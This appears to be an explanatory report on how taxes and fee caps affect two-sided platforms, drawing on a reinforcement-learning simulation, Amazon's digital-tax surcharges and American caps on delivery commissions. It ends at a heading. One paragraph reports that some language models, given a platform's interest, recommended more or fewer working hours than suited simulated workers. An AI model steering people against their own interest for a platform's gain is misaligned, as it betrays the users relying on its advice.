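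Each request that a seller fulfils is worth 2 minus the distance between the request and the seller. Visiting a seller in person costs the buyer 1, while trading through the platform costs nothing beyond the registration fee. Buyer 1 knows only Seller 2, and Buyer 2 knows both sellers. A seller earns 1 per sale and has a fixed cost of m, so it needs m sales to stay in business. The platform charges buyers one registration fee and sellers another, and takes no commission.

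Without a platform, hardly anyone trades. Buyer 1's requests in the middle of the line are worth 1 + ε with Seller 2, which leaves ε after the visit's cost of 1. Buyer 2's requests are worth only 1 − ε, so Buyer 2 doesn't visit. Seller 2 makes m sales and breaks even, Seller 1 makes none and goes bankrupt, and total welfare is εm.

Suppose a platform maximises revenue and always recommends the registered seller who best fits the request. If it kept both sellers, Seller 1 would make m sales, just enough to cover its fixed cost. Both sellers pay the same fee, so the platform would have to charge them nothing and could collect only (4 − 4ε)m, all from buyers. It earns more by setting a fee that only Seller 2 can pay. It charges sellers 3m, which is all that Seller 2 has left from its 4m sales after its fixed cost, and charges each buyer (1 + ε)m. Seller 1 still goes bankrupt, but welfare rises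 to 6m because buyers no longer need to travel.

If the platform can also choose the matches, it sends Buyer 1's requests in the middle of the line to Seller 1, which makes each worth 1 − ε instead of 1 + ε. Each seller then makes 2m sales and can afford a fee of m. If the platform diverted fewer requests, Seller 1 could not afford that fee. Revenue rises to (6 − 4ε)m, both sellers survive, and welfare is (7 − 4ε)m.

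In the last version, the platform goes back to recommending the best match but maximises its revenue plus α times its users' surplus. If α is above 1/2 + 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.67 when ε is 0.1, keeping Seller 1 is worth the lost revenue, so the platform drops the seller fee to zero. Every request then goes to the seller who suits it best, and welfare reaches its maximum, (7 − 2ε)m. The platform still charges buyers as much as it can without losing either of them, because it values its revenue more than its users' surplus as long as α is below 1.

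| | No platform | Revenue only, best match | Revenue only, platform chooses matches | Revenue plus user surplus, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | εm | 6m | (7 − 4ε)m | (7 − 2ε)m |
| Platform revenue | 0 | (5 + 2ε)m | (6 − 4ε)m | (4 − 4ε)m |
| Buyer fee | none | (1 + ε)m | (2 − 2ε)m | (2 − 2ε)m |
| Seller fee | none | 3m | m | 0 |
| Buyer 1's surplus | εm | εm | m | (1 + 2ε)m |
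| Buyer 2's surplus | 0 | (1 − 3ε)m | 0 | 0 |
| Seller 1 | bankrupt | bankrupt | breaks even | breaks even |
| Seller 2's surplus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2m |

In this market, a law that restricted the platform to recommending each buyer's best match would bankrupt Seller 1 and, with ε at 0.1, reduce welfare from 6.6m to 6m. Even the buyers as a group would lose slightly, although Buyer 2 would gain. Including user surplus in the platform's objective changes the reward, as a tax does. Compared with letting the platform choose matches, this adds little to welfare but reduces the platform's share of the total gains from 85% to 53%. These results depend on the positions of the buyers and sellers, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does.

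### Ten buyers, ten sellers and a shock

In the full model, ten buyers and ten sellers trade over 12 periods, each representing roughly a month. Wang and colleagues place them on a square, where one side represents the type of food and the other its price, from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive. A seller's position sets its price, and production costs between 20% and 40% of that price. In the main version, most buyers and sellers cluster around a price of 0.4, with a few "niche" ones further out. Two other versions, one with everyone spread evenly and one with a cheap cluster and an expensive one, give broadly the same results.

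Each buyer knows a random selection of the sellers and can visit only those in person. Buyers take turns, and each makes ten requests per period. Each request varies randomly around the buyer's usual taste and price. A trade is worth e^(−2d) to the buyer, where d is the distance between the request and the seller. A perfect match is worth 1, and a match at a distance of 0.35 is worth about half as much. A visit in person costs the buyer μ. Registered buyers also receive one recommendation per request, which they can ignore if a seller they know is worth more to them after the cost of the visit.

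The shock changes only μ. In the first three periods and the last three, μ is 0.1, so almost any seller the buyer knows is worth a visit. In between, μ rises to a peak between 0.8 and 1 in the schedule that Wang and colleagues plot. At 0.9, only a seller within about 0.05 of the request is worth a visit, and trade outside the platform nearly stops.

Each period begins with the platform announcing a registration fee for buyers, another for sellers, and a commission. Some users then reconsider whether to register, given these fees and the current μ. Requests, recommendations and trades follow. At the end of the period, everyone adds up what they gained and paid. A seller that goes two periods in a row without a positive surplus goes bankrupt and never returns.

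A user who reconsiders estimates the surplus available on and off the platform, assuming that nobody else switches and that the previous period's requests come again. If these estimates are u on the platform and v off it, the user registers with probability

e^(u + i) / (e^(u + i) + e^(v + j)),

where i and j represent inertia, the tendency to stick with an earlier choice. For a user who has been on the platform for n periods in a row, i is the logarithm of n and j is zero. The odds of staying are therefore n times what they would be without inertia. If both options look equally good, a restaurant that has been registered for four periods stays with a probability of 80%. Wang and colleagues cite evidence of such habits among users of food delivery after the pandemic, as well as among people choosing health and car insurance. Inertia also gives the platform some room to raise fees on established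 users before they leave.

The platform's revenue in each period is

P_B × (registered buyers) + P_S × (registered sellers) + P_R × (value of sales through the platform),

where P_B and P_S are the two registration fees and P_R is the commission. The commission is a small source of income unless its rate is high. In the main market, the buyers' budgets add up to only about 40 per period, so a 10% commission brings in 4 at most. A registration fee of 2 brings in 20 if all ten sellers pay it. A platform that loses commission income can therefore replace it with a fairly small increase in registration fees.

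### How the platform learns

The platform sees which users are registered, what they request and buy through it, its own fees, and the current μ. It does not see which sellers a buyer already knows or what anyone trades elsewhere, so its decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

Each registration fee can range from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2, and the commission from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues search the 28,611 possible combinations with a method called advantage actor-critic. One part of a neural network, the actor, gives a probability for every level of each fee, and the platform draws its fees from these probabilities. Another part, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes the chosen fees more likely when the reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. A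 small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out stops the actor from settling on one set of fees too early.

The network also has a memory, which carries information from one period to the next. This helps because reactions to past fees give clues about what the platform cannot see. For example, if many buyers leave after a small fee increase, they probably know good sellers elsewhere.

Training lasts 30,000 runs of 12 periods each. If a period is a month, that is 30,000 years of setting fees, far more practice than any company could get from its own customers. Wang and colleagues then average the results over 100 test runs with two separately trained platforms.

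Buyers and sellers follow the fixed rules for joining and trading rather than learning in this way, so they are part of the environment to which the platform adapts. The regulator does not learn either, since the researchers choose each regulatory rule. The model therefore covers the part of the Stackelberg game in which a platform finds its best response to a given rule.

A 20% tax on commission income enters through the reward, which then includes only 80% of the last term in the revenue formula.

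A 10% cap on the commission reduces the platform's action space from eleven levels to two, zero and 10%. The platform cannot break the cap, so the simulation provides no evidence about detection or fines.

The third kind of rule is a freeze, which fixes all three fees at the levels that would earn the most in a market without a shock. The platform then learns how to match rather than what to charge. In each period, it chooses how good a recommendation must be, as a fraction of the best match available, and how to pick among the sellers who meet that standard. It can pick either the seller who has gained least from the platform so far in that period or the one who brings the platform the most revenue. Each period's reward includes the registration fees users pay for the next period, so the platform learns quickly whether its matching keeps users on the platform.

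In the runs with taxes or caps, the platform always recommends the best match. Wang and colleagues did not let it learn fees and matching together in any run, to keep the problem manageable and the results easy to interpret. In the two-buyer example, though, the platform saved Seller 1 by adjusting both at once.

### What the platform does with no rule

Wang and colleagues first tested the platform in single-period markets with no shock. They found its best fees with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which fees to try next. The platform raised total welfare in all of these markets, both by introducing buyers to new sellers and by saving them the cost of a visit. Its revenue grew as buyers knew fewer sellers or as visits became more expensive. Where buyers knew almost no sellers, or could hardly go out, it could take the entire surplus.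 A shock makes visits expensive, so it gives the platform more power over its users.

In the full 12-period market, the learning platform uses that power to raise its fees during the shock. Total welfare is still generally higher than it would be without a platform, especially during the shock, when very few trades would otherwise happen. But welfare does not recover fully after the shock, because some sellers have gone bankrupt and the remaining buyers get worse matches. Welfare also fails to recover in the market without a platform, but buyers and sellers together have less surplus after the shock with the platform than if it had never existed.

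The platform barely changes how many sellers go bankrupt, but it has a large effect on which ones do.

| Sellers | Definition | Bankrupt with no platform | Bankrupt with a revenue-maximising platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All ten sellers | 55% | 57% |
| Core | Near the centre of the market, with at least two buyers nearby | 33% | 46% |
| Niche | Far from the centre, with at most one buyer nearby | 88% | 45% |
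| Cheap | Prices in the lowest quarter | 52% | 81% |

Niche sellers gain the most. Few buyers are close to them, and those buyers may not know them, so an introduction from the platform can keep these sellers in business.

Cheap sellers suffer because a registration fee is the same for everyone. A seller with a price of 0.2 and production costs of 30% makes 0.14 on each sale, so it needs 15 sales in a period to cover a registration fee of 2, even before paying any commission. A seller with a price of 0.6 needs only five. Refusing to register doesn't help during the shock, because almost nobody visits in person. As cheap sellers disappear, buyers who prefer low prices have to buy from expensive ones.

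The platform lets so many of its sellers fail, even though it has an interest in their future fees, partly perhaps because each run ends three periods after the shock. When a seller goes bankrupt late in the shock, the platform loses only a few more periods of fees, whereas a real company might look further ahead. The platform in these runs also cannot help a particular struggling seller, because it charges every seller the same fees and always recommends the best match. Its objective matters too, since the share of bankrupt sellers falls to 29% when Wang and colleagues add users' surplus to the reward.

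### Comparison with Uber Eats

As a basic check on the model, Wang and colleagues compare it with what happened on Uber Eats when American cities locked down in March 2020. The number of trades on the simulated platform rises by around 50% during the shock, which they find similar to the surge in demand in Atlanta.

The observed data come from *COVID-19 and Digital Resilience* (Raj, Sundararajan and You, 2020), which covers orders from small restaurant businesses in five cities between February and May 2020. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the three researchers, You. The number of times people opened the app and appeared to want a meal rose by between 25% in Miami and nearly 75% in San Francisco. Completed orders rose less, by between 3% in New York, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, and 51% in San Francisco. An increase of 50% is therefore typical of interest in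 ordering but at the top of the range for completed orders, which are the closer comparison because the simulation counts completed trades.

Orders lagged behind interest partly because many restaurants closed or stopped taking orders. The number open on Uber Eats fell by 38% in New York and by 7% in San Francisco. Those that stayed open were much busier. In Atlanta, a restaurant that was open on a given day received about 37% more orders than before the lockdown.

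Raj and colleagues also find a conflict of interest between restaurants and the platform. When the share of a cuisine's restaurants that were open rose by ten percentage points, each one's daily orders fell by about 6%. But total orders in a city were higher on days when more restaurants were open. This fits the model's assumption that a platform benefits from a wide range of sellers, although the link may partly reflect restaurants choosing to open on days when they expected more customers.

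The match in demand only weakly supports the model, because almost any model in which a crisis makes shopping in person costly would move trade onto the platform. The size of the increase also depends on how severe the researchers make the shock. Raj and colleagues had no data on restaurants' revenue and did not study fees, so their results cannot confirm that a platform would raise fees in a crisis or that cheap restaurants would fail first.

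## Taxes on profit and taxes on single fees

Wang and colleagues taxed their simulated platform in four ways, and welfare still fell after the shock each time. A tax changes what a platform does only if it makes some settings less profitable relative to others, which the simplest tax on profit does not do.

### Why a tax on all profit changes nothing

A tax on the two-fee platform's whole profit did not change its fees, because the most profitable setting before tax is also the most profitable after it. The same is true of software that learns to maximise rewards over many periods. A tax at rate t multiplies every reward by 1 − t, so it multiplies every policy's score by 1 − t and leaves their ranking unchanged. The company therefore has no reason to retrain the software, provided the rate stays the same. If the rate is due to rise next year, later rewards shrink by more than earlier ones,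 which favours policies that earn money sooner.

A tax shrinks the profit but not the bonus that Wang and colleagues use to keep their platform experimenting, so the software experiments slightly more. If one fee earns more than another by exactly the weight of the bonus, the software chooses it over the other at odds of 2.7 to 1 without a tax and 2.2 to 1 with a 20% tax. The effect on their platform would be negligible, because they set the weight at 0.01 and registration fees move in steps of 0.2 per user.

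The result also fails if the reward includes anything besides profit. In the market with two buyers and two sellers, the platform kept Seller 1 in business only if it gave users' surplus a weight above about 0.67. A platform with a weight of 0.6 would let Seller 1 fail. After a 20% tax, each dollar of revenue counts for 80 cents, so the relative weight on surplus rises to 0.75 and the platform keeps Seller 1 in business.

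Finally, the tax has to treat losses like gains. Suppose a new fee has an even chance of earning $100 or losing $80, for an average gain of $10. A 25% tax that refunds a quarter of any loss leaves an average gain of $7.50. Without the refund, the average becomes a loss of $2.50 and the platform doesn't try the fee. A large company can usually deduct the loss from profits elsewhere, so this matters more for new platforms.

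### Costs, exit and investment

A tax on revenue changes the best setting when the platform has costs it cannot deduct. With revenue R, costs C and tax rate t, the platform keeps (1 − t)R − C, and the setting that maximises this also maximises R − C/(1 − t). A 20% tax on revenue therefore changes fees as much as a 25% rise in costs. On the two-fee platform, it would raise each fee from $4 to $4.17.

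A 3% revenue tax, a common rate for digital companies, affects fees like a 3.1% rise in costs. Its effect on profit can be much larger. A company that makes ten cents of profit per dollar of revenue loses 30% of its profit to the tax. The burden grows when several taxed companies handle the same sale, because each pays tax on money that it passes to the next. In *Taxing the Matchmakers*, a critical study from the Tax Foundation, Cole (2026) describes a travel booking in which a 3% tax takes about 39% of the companies' combined income.

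Even a tax on true profit can make a platform leave. Suppose a ride-hailing company earns $1 million a year in a small country and could earn $900,000 after tax by moving the same staff elsewhere. A 5% tax changes nothing, but a 20% tax would leave the company only $800,000 if it stayed, so it would move. Its fees would not change gradually beforehand, so the regulator would get no warning from them.

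How a profit tax affects investment depends on what the company may deduct, and when. Suppose a $100 investment earns $9 a year indefinitely and the company requires a return of 8%. If a 20% tax applies to the $9 and the company can never deduct the $100, the return falls to 7.2% and the company doesn't invest. If it can deduct the whole $100 at once, it saves $20 in tax, so it puts in only $80 and earns $7.20 a year after tax. That is a 9% return, the same as without the tax.

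Wang and colleagues' platform has no costs, cannot leave the market and has nothing to invest in, so a tax at one rate on all its fees would be a pure profit tax and should not change how the platform sets them. Each of the taxes they tested covers only some of the fees.

### Four taxes on the simulated platform

Each of the four taxes took 20% of a different part of the platform's income: buyers' registration fees, sellers' registration fees, commissions, and everything sellers pay.

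Under the tax on commissions, the platform lowered its commission and raised registration fees during and after the shock. Sellers had more surplus than with no tax, and buyers had less. Under the tax on sellers' registration fees, the platform raised its commission considerably, and sellers were worse off than with no tax. The other two taxes fit the same pattern, in which the platform raises the fees that are not taxed. When the tax covers everything that sellers pay, the only untaxed fee is the one for buyers.

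Part of the harm to sellers may come from the simulation allowing commissions to change only in steps of ten percentage points. A seller with production costs of 30% keeps 60% of the price at a commission of 10%, and 50% at a commission of 20%, so the smallest possible increase cuts that seller's margin by a sixth. A platform that could raise its commission by half a point might have done less damage, although it would have had the same reason to raise it.

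Higher rates did not help. Wang and colleagues also tried 40% and 60%, and the fees differed but the pattern did not.

None of these four taxes gave the platform more reason to keep sellers in business, so bankruptcies still reduced welfare after the shock. Adding users' surplus to the platform's reward had roughly halved bankruptcies, so the taxes fell short because of what they taxed. That reward is closer to a tax on measured harm than to a tax on fees.

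The model also does not include a government that spends the tax revenue. Giving that revenue to struggling restaurants might save some of them, but that would be an effect of the spending, not the tax.

### When a tax lowers the fee it falls on

In an ordinary market, a tax on sales usually raises the price. On a two-sided platform it can lower the price, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose 12 − p sellers join a platform that charges each of them p dollars. Each seller costs the platform c dollars to serve and attracts buyers who bring in a dollars from an untaxed source, such as memberships. If a tax takes a share t of the seller fees, the platform earns most by charging

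p = 6 + (c − a) / (2(1 − t)).

If a seller costs $1 to serve and brings in $5 from buyers, the platform charges the seller $4 with no tax and $3.50 with a 20% tax on the fee, and the number of sellers rises from 8 to 8.5. If a seller costs $5 and brings in $1, the fee rises from $8 to $8.50 and the number of sellers falls from 4 to 3.5. The tax makes the seller's own payment worth less to the platform, so the fee depends more on whether the seller brings in more from buyers than it costs to serve. The simulated platform serves sellers at no cost, which is consistent with it lowering the commission when the commission was taxed.

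Kind, Koethenbuerger and Schjelderup developed the general theory in papers from 2008 and 2010, and *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) applies it to online retail. A percentage tax on one side gives the platform a reason to earn more from the other, and in some cases the platform lowers prices and sells more on both sides. This can raise welfare, because a monopoly platform often serves too few people. On the two-fee platform, for example, a 60% tax on seller-fee revenue would push the seller fee to zero and the buyer fee to $6. Total welfare would rise from $432 to $440, but buyers would be worse off and the treasury would collect nothing.

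D'Annunzio and colleagues studied platforms that charge several fees at once, as Amazon does, and found that a tax can correct undersupply only if each kind of fee has its own rate. The digital taxes that governments actually impose apply one rate to all the fees they cover, so they do not meet this condition. Belleflamme and Toulemonde found that when platforms compete, a percentage tax may help users on the taxed side but hurts those on the other.

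Models differ on how a digital tax affects consumers. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite one from 2024 in which the tax intensifies competition with ordinary shops and so lowers consumer prices. In Kind, Schindler and Schjelderup (2025), *Taxing One Side Hurts the Other*, a platform sells devices to consumers and advertising to firms, and a digital tax can weaken price competition and leave consumers worse off. It can also reduce the country's total tax revenue, as the platform moves its business to the untaxed side. To tell which of these models applies, a regulator would need to know a good deal about the platform's costs and how strongly each side attracts the other.

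### The direct effect and the platform's response

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, split the effect of a tax into two parts. Their tax falls on workers, who keep a share m of each extra dollar they earn. The platform steers workers towards doing more, for instance through bonus messages or the order in which it lists tasks. It chooses the intensity of steering, β, which costs it C(β), and it gains r for every dollar that workers earn. Let Y(β, m) be the workers' total earnings and W(m, β) their welfare. If a tax cut raises m slightly, welfare changes at the rate

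W_m + W_β × dβ*/dm,

where subscripts mark derivatives and β* is the platform's preferred intensity. The first term is the workers' gain if the platform steers them exactly as before. The second is the effect of the change in steering. The platform's response is

dβ*/dm = rY_βm / (C″ − rY_ββ).

The denominator is positive whenever the platform is at a well-behaved optimum, so the direction depends on the sign of Y_βm. That sign is positive if steering works better when workers keep more of their pay, but economic theory does not determine whether this is the case.

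Suppose a tax cut would be worth $10 million to drivers if nothing else changed. If bonus messages become more effective, the platform sends more of them, and the extra hours might cost drivers $3 million in fatigue and lost time, canceling 30% of the gain. If the messages become less effective, the platform sends fewer, and drivers gain more than $10 million.

The same paper tests how language models steer. Five models each recommended weekly working hours to simulated workers under tax rates of 10%, 20% and 35%. When the instructions added a platform's interest in completed work, Claude mostly kept recommending the hours that were best for the worker. GPT-mini tended to recommend more hours and GLM fewer, while Qwen moved in both directions. The experiment did not let a platform revise its instructions after a tax change, so it did not measure the second term.

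The split is simpler for a tax on the platform itself. Diners and restaurants don't pay that tax, so it affects them only through the platform's response.

### What companies did about digital services taxes

Digital services taxes give some evidence of that response. They take a percentage of the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in a country. Governments introduced them because these companies can easily move profits to places with low taxes. In 2018 the European Commission estimated that digital businesses paid an effective tax rate of 9.5%, against 23.2% for traditional ones. France, Italy and Spain charge 3% and Britain 2%. The taxes apply only to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million (£500 million in Britain). Amazon pays them on the fees it charges other sellers but not on its own retail sales.

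Within days of the French law, Amazon announced that it would raise sellers' fees in France by 3% from October 2019, its first such surcharge, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). The percentage applies to the fee, so a €3 commission on a €20 item becomes €3.09. Amazon added 2% to several fees in Britain in September 2020, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. The Logic (2025) reported that by January 2025 Amazon was charging Canadian sellers an extra 3%. Canada's government announced five months later that it would scrap its tax. In 2026 Amazon extended the 3% charge to more foreign sellers in its French, Italian and Spanish stores, according to its *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*. One seller replied that a business its size would not owe the British tax on its own website,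 but pays it through Amazon.

According to VATupdate, Google and Apple announced charges on the same day in September 2020. Google's applied to advertisers in Britain, Austria and Turkey, with a 5% surcharge in Austria. Apple's applied to app developers in Italy, France, Britain and Turkey.

Not every company passed the tax on at once. IT Pro reported that eBay declined to pass it on in Britain. Meta absorbed the taxes for years, then told advertisers that it would add "location fees" from July 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe's Digital Taxes* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Meta shifts European digital tax costs to advertisers* (2026) lists fees of 2% to 5% across Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain.

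A surcharge on an invoice does not show who bears the tax. Advertisers may respond to a 3% surcharge by bidding less for each advertisement, in which case Meta would still bear part of the cost. A company can also pass on a tax without mentioning it, by raising its ordinary fees. To find out who bore the tax, researchers have to compare fees and prices in places where it applied with those in places where it did not.

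### Who paid Amazon's tax

Langenmayr and Muddasani collected the fees that Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022 for storing, packing and delivering sellers' goods. They compared four countries that had the tax with Germany, which did not. Fees rose by about 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, close to the 3% tax. They rose by 6.8% in Britain and by 1.6% in Italy, where the rise was too small to distinguish from no change.

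The estimated average fee increase depends on the statistical method. In the 2025 draft, Langenmayr and Muddasani concluded that Amazon had passed on about half the tax, although their alternative estimates of the average increase ranged from 2% to 5%. In the 2026 version, they conclude that fees rose by roughly the full tax in most countries. British fees rose by more than three times the tax rate, so that increase probably includes other rising costs. The study has only one country that never had the tax, which makes it hard to separate the effect of those costs from the effect of the tax.

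The 2025 draft also compares Amazon's prices with those of other sellers offering the same product through Amazon's delivery service. Only the other sellers' sales incurred the tax. Their prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% relative to Amazon's. In France, this added €0.25 to €0.53 to the price of a typical product, while the tax would be about €0.25 on a €21.50 item with a €5.20 delivery fee and a 15% commission. The extra amount consumers paid in France, Spain and Britain was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon paid. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest rounding, changes in other fees and sellers' pricing strategies as explanations. If Amazon also raised its own prices, the true effect was larger.

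Books provide a check because French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books, so sellers could not raise it. Book prices in those countries did not respond to the tax. In Britain, which has no such law, book prices rose much like other prices.

Amazon raised the taxed fees, whereas the simulated platform lowered the taxed commission and raised other fees. Amazon also left the price of Prime, its membership for buyers, unchanged until August 2022, when it changed the price in all five countries at once, including Germany. Costs may explain why the taxed fees moved in opposite directions. Storing and delivering goods is expensive, so by the formula above a tax should push Amazon's fees up, while the simulated platform has no cost of serving sellers. A government that relied on a simulation without these costs would misjudge both the direction and the size of the change.

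Sellers may bear more of the cost than the European price data suggest. In *Incidence of Platform Fees*, Tsai (2021) studied two increases in Amazon's seller fees that affected only some products, and found that sellers passed about 45% of the increase on to consumers. A seller whose competitors face no increase is less able to raise prices, which may explain part of the difference from the European data. Before the French tax took effect, an impact assessment cited by the Tax Foundation predicted that consumers would bear 55% of it, sellers 40% and digital companies 5%.

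### Forbidding the surcharge

Maryland's 2021 law taxes digital advertising at 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue, and the state expected to raise up to $250 million a year, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down "Pass-Through" Ban in Maryland's Digital Ad Tax* (2025). The law also tried to stop companies from passing the tax on to customers by barring them from charging for it through a separate fee, surcharge or line on the bill.

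In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that this ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to the National Law Review, companies could still raise their prices, so the ban only stopped them from telling customers why. The court left the tax itself in force while separate challenges continued in Maryland's tax court.

The ban would have done little for advertisers even if it had survived, because it restricted only what a company could write on an invoice and let it charge any price. To keep the tax from reaching customers, a government has to restrict the price, as the French and Spanish book laws do. Under those laws, booksellers have to absorb whatever Amazon adds to their fees.

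The larger legal threat to these taxes in 2026 came from trade policy. In June, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The Supreme Court had struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, so it is unclear which law would support the new one. More than a dozen countries had digital services taxes by then, and the European Union was again considering one (Michel, *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*). A long-negotiated international agreement on dividing the right to tax multinational profits would require countries to repeal these taxes, but it is uncertain whether it will take effect.

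Fear of pass-through has also begun to influence policy. In May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered large streaming services to spend 15% of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programmes. KPMG notes that two weeks later the government told the regulator to review the decision because subscribers might end up paying.

### Taxes as a source of money

The case for taxing platforms is stronger when the government only wants revenue. A tax that leaves every fee unchanged is useless for changing behaviour, but it is close to ideal for raising money because it takes a share of the gains without preventing any trades. A well-designed profit tax comes close to this, provided the company cannot move its profits abroad.

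Digital services taxes give up some of that neutrality to make avoidance harder. They raised £713 million in Britain and €279 million in Spain in 2022, about 0.1% of all tax revenue. Five companies paid around 90% of the British total.

Some supporters argue that platforms earn unusually high profits from having users in a country, and that the country should be able to tax those profits. Serving one more user costs some digital companies very little. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* points out that if companies bear the tax themselves for that reason, the country collects money at the expense of their owners, many of whom live abroad. This argument fits search advertising better than warehouses and deliveries, and the Amazon evidence counts against it for online retail.

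If consumers bear the tax, the government still raises revenue, but the tax works like a sales tax on goods from small online sellers. Governments already have broader consumption taxes that spread the burden more evenly. In *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) favour relying more on broad taxes in the customers' country. Langenmayr and Muddasani note that a digital tax may still help ordinary shops compete with Amazon, but a government with that aim wants prices on the platform to rise.

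A tax on a single fee also raises less revenue the more easily the platform can move its earnings to an untaxed fee. A tax high enough to eliminate the fee raises no revenue.

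## Caps on one fee and caps on every fee

The platform can respond to a cap on one fee, as it can to a tax on one fee, by earning the money elsewhere. Unlike the tax, the cap is certain to lower that fee if the platform obeys, but the regulator still has no control over what buyers and sellers pay in total.

### Why capping one fee raises another

Suppose a delivery platform pays a courier $9 to deliver a $30 meal. With a 30% commission, the restaurant pays the platform $9, which covers the delivery even if the diner pays no fee. If a city caps the commission at 15%, the restaurant pays only $4.50. Losing a diner now costs the platform less, so it raises the diner's fee. This is the same see-saw effect as on the two-fee platform.

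Sullivan (2025), in *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*, writes the most profitable consumer fee for a platform without rivals as

c = k + μ − m,

where k is the cost of one more order, m is the commission revenue that comes with it, and μ is a markup that is larger when diners react less to fees. A commission cap lowers m, so c rises. If each extra dollar drives away the same percentage of diners, μ stays constant and the platform adds the whole lost amount to the consumer fee. On the two-fee platform, μ shrinks as the buyer fee rises, which is why the platform added back only 50 cents per dollar.

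### A guarantee when there is only one fee

A cap is most reliable when the platform has no second fee to raise. Ma analyses a market with only one fee, in which every seller has one item and every buyer wants one. Each buyer can trade with some of the sellers without the platform. A seller that joins the platform can trade with every buyer but pays the platform a share α of its price. Buyers pay the platform nothing.

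The fee reduces welfare by keeping some sellers off the platform. Ma proves that the best possible welfare, with every buyer able to trade with every seller, is at most

(2 − α)/(1 − α)

times the actual welfare. This ratio equals 1 + 1/(1 − α), and the reasoning behind it is short if no seller randomises its decision. A seller stays off the platform only if it already earns at least 1 − α of the price it could get there. Sellers' potential earnings on the platform are therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times their present earnings, which cannot exceed actual welfare. The best possible welfare is at most these potential earnings plus what the buyers already add to the market, and that too cannot exceed actual welfare.

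With a 30% cap, the market achieves at least 41% of the best possible welfare. Halving the cap to 15% raises this guarantee only to 46%. Even a platform that charges no fee guarantees only 50%, because sellers who would gain nothing by joining may stay away. Ma shows that for every cap α, some market achieves only the guaranteed share, though most markets could do much better. Without a cap, the platform's preferred fee leaves some markets with only a tiny fraction of the possible welfare, and that fraction shrinks as the market grows.

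The guarantee also holds when several platforms compete and when sellers have production costs. It does not cover a platform that can also charge buyers, so it has little bearing on food delivery.

### One cap and three caps in the simulation

Wang and colleagues simulated a platform that charges three fees. When they capped its commission at 10%, it learned to raise registration fees. More buyers and sellers then stayed off the platform, especially before the shock, when visiting a seller in person was still cheap. The smallest sellers probably lost the most from this shift in fees. For a seller with a price of 0.2, an increase of 0.4 in the registration fee costs as much as a 10% commission on 20 sales.

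Wang and colleagues then capped all three fees, at 2 for each registration fee and 10% for the commission. The platform almost always charged the maximum, though it set a lower buyer fee before the shock. With ten buyers and ten sellers, it could collect at most about 44 per period, however desperate its users became. Total welfare held up through the shock, and more sellers survived to offer buyers good matches afterwards.

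Wang and colleagues call the effect on bankruptcies moderately positive. The caps still hurt sellers with low prices, who need many sales to cover a registration fee of 2.

The caps were also well chosen. The limits on the seller fee and the commission equal what the platform would charge in a market without a shock, and a regulator would need to know the market in detail to find those levels. The platform in this run could not respond by changing its recommendations.

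### What happened when cities capped commissions

American cities ran something close to the first of these experiments. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments, covering about 60 million people, had capped what delivery platforms could charge restaurants. Most set the cap at 15%, half the usual commission. Some caps did not apply to chain restaurants.

The caps started at different times in different places, so Sullivan could compare changes in areas with and without them. The data include consumer panel receipts for about 448,000 restaurant orders in 14 metropolitan areas in the second quarter of 2021 alone. Sullivan added monthly lists of the restaurants on each platform and recorded fees by requesting delivery quotes on the platforms' websites.

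Sullivan's *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (2024 draft) reports that the caps raised consumer fees by 7% to 20%, depending on the platform, and reduced platform sales by 7%. The share of restaurants on at least one platform rose by 3.9 percentage points. Restaurants made up for most of the lost platform sales with direct orders, on which they pay no commission.

The 2025 version gives similar results for orders, with a fall of about 6% on platforms and a rise of 4.5% in direct orders. Its fee estimates vary more. DoorDash's consumer fees rose by about 28%, the only increase clearly distinguishable from zero. Uber Eats' rose by about 7%, and the estimate for Grubhub is too imprecise to be useful. Some of these increases were explicit. For example, after Chicago capped commissions, DoorDash added a $2.50 "Chicago Fee" to each order.

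These comparisons assume that, without the caps, ordering in capped and uncapped areas would have followed the same trend. That is a strong assumption in a pandemic, because cities may have imposed caps when their restaurants were suffering most. Sullivan adjusts for local Covid cases, the strictness of state restrictions and how people of different political leanings responded to the virus. These adjustments help but cannot account for every other difference between the cities.

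Restaurants lowered their menu prices, which offset part of the increase in fees for diners. Sullivan estimates that a meal on DoorDash costs 21% more than the same meal ordered directly when the commission is 30%, and 9% more when it is 15%. Halving the commission raised the total cost of ordering through a platform, including fees and menu prices, by only about 2%.

If restaurants adjusted their prices fully and freely, the market would be one-sided by Rochet and Tirole's test, and a commission cap would have no effect. Sullivan rejects this because the caps did change sales and the number of restaurants that joined. In the estimated model, restaurants take account of only about 70% of the commission when they set prices. Platforms encourage them to keep delivery prices close to those in the restaurant, and some restaurants may fear that customers would resent a large difference.

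### Where the restaurants' gain goes

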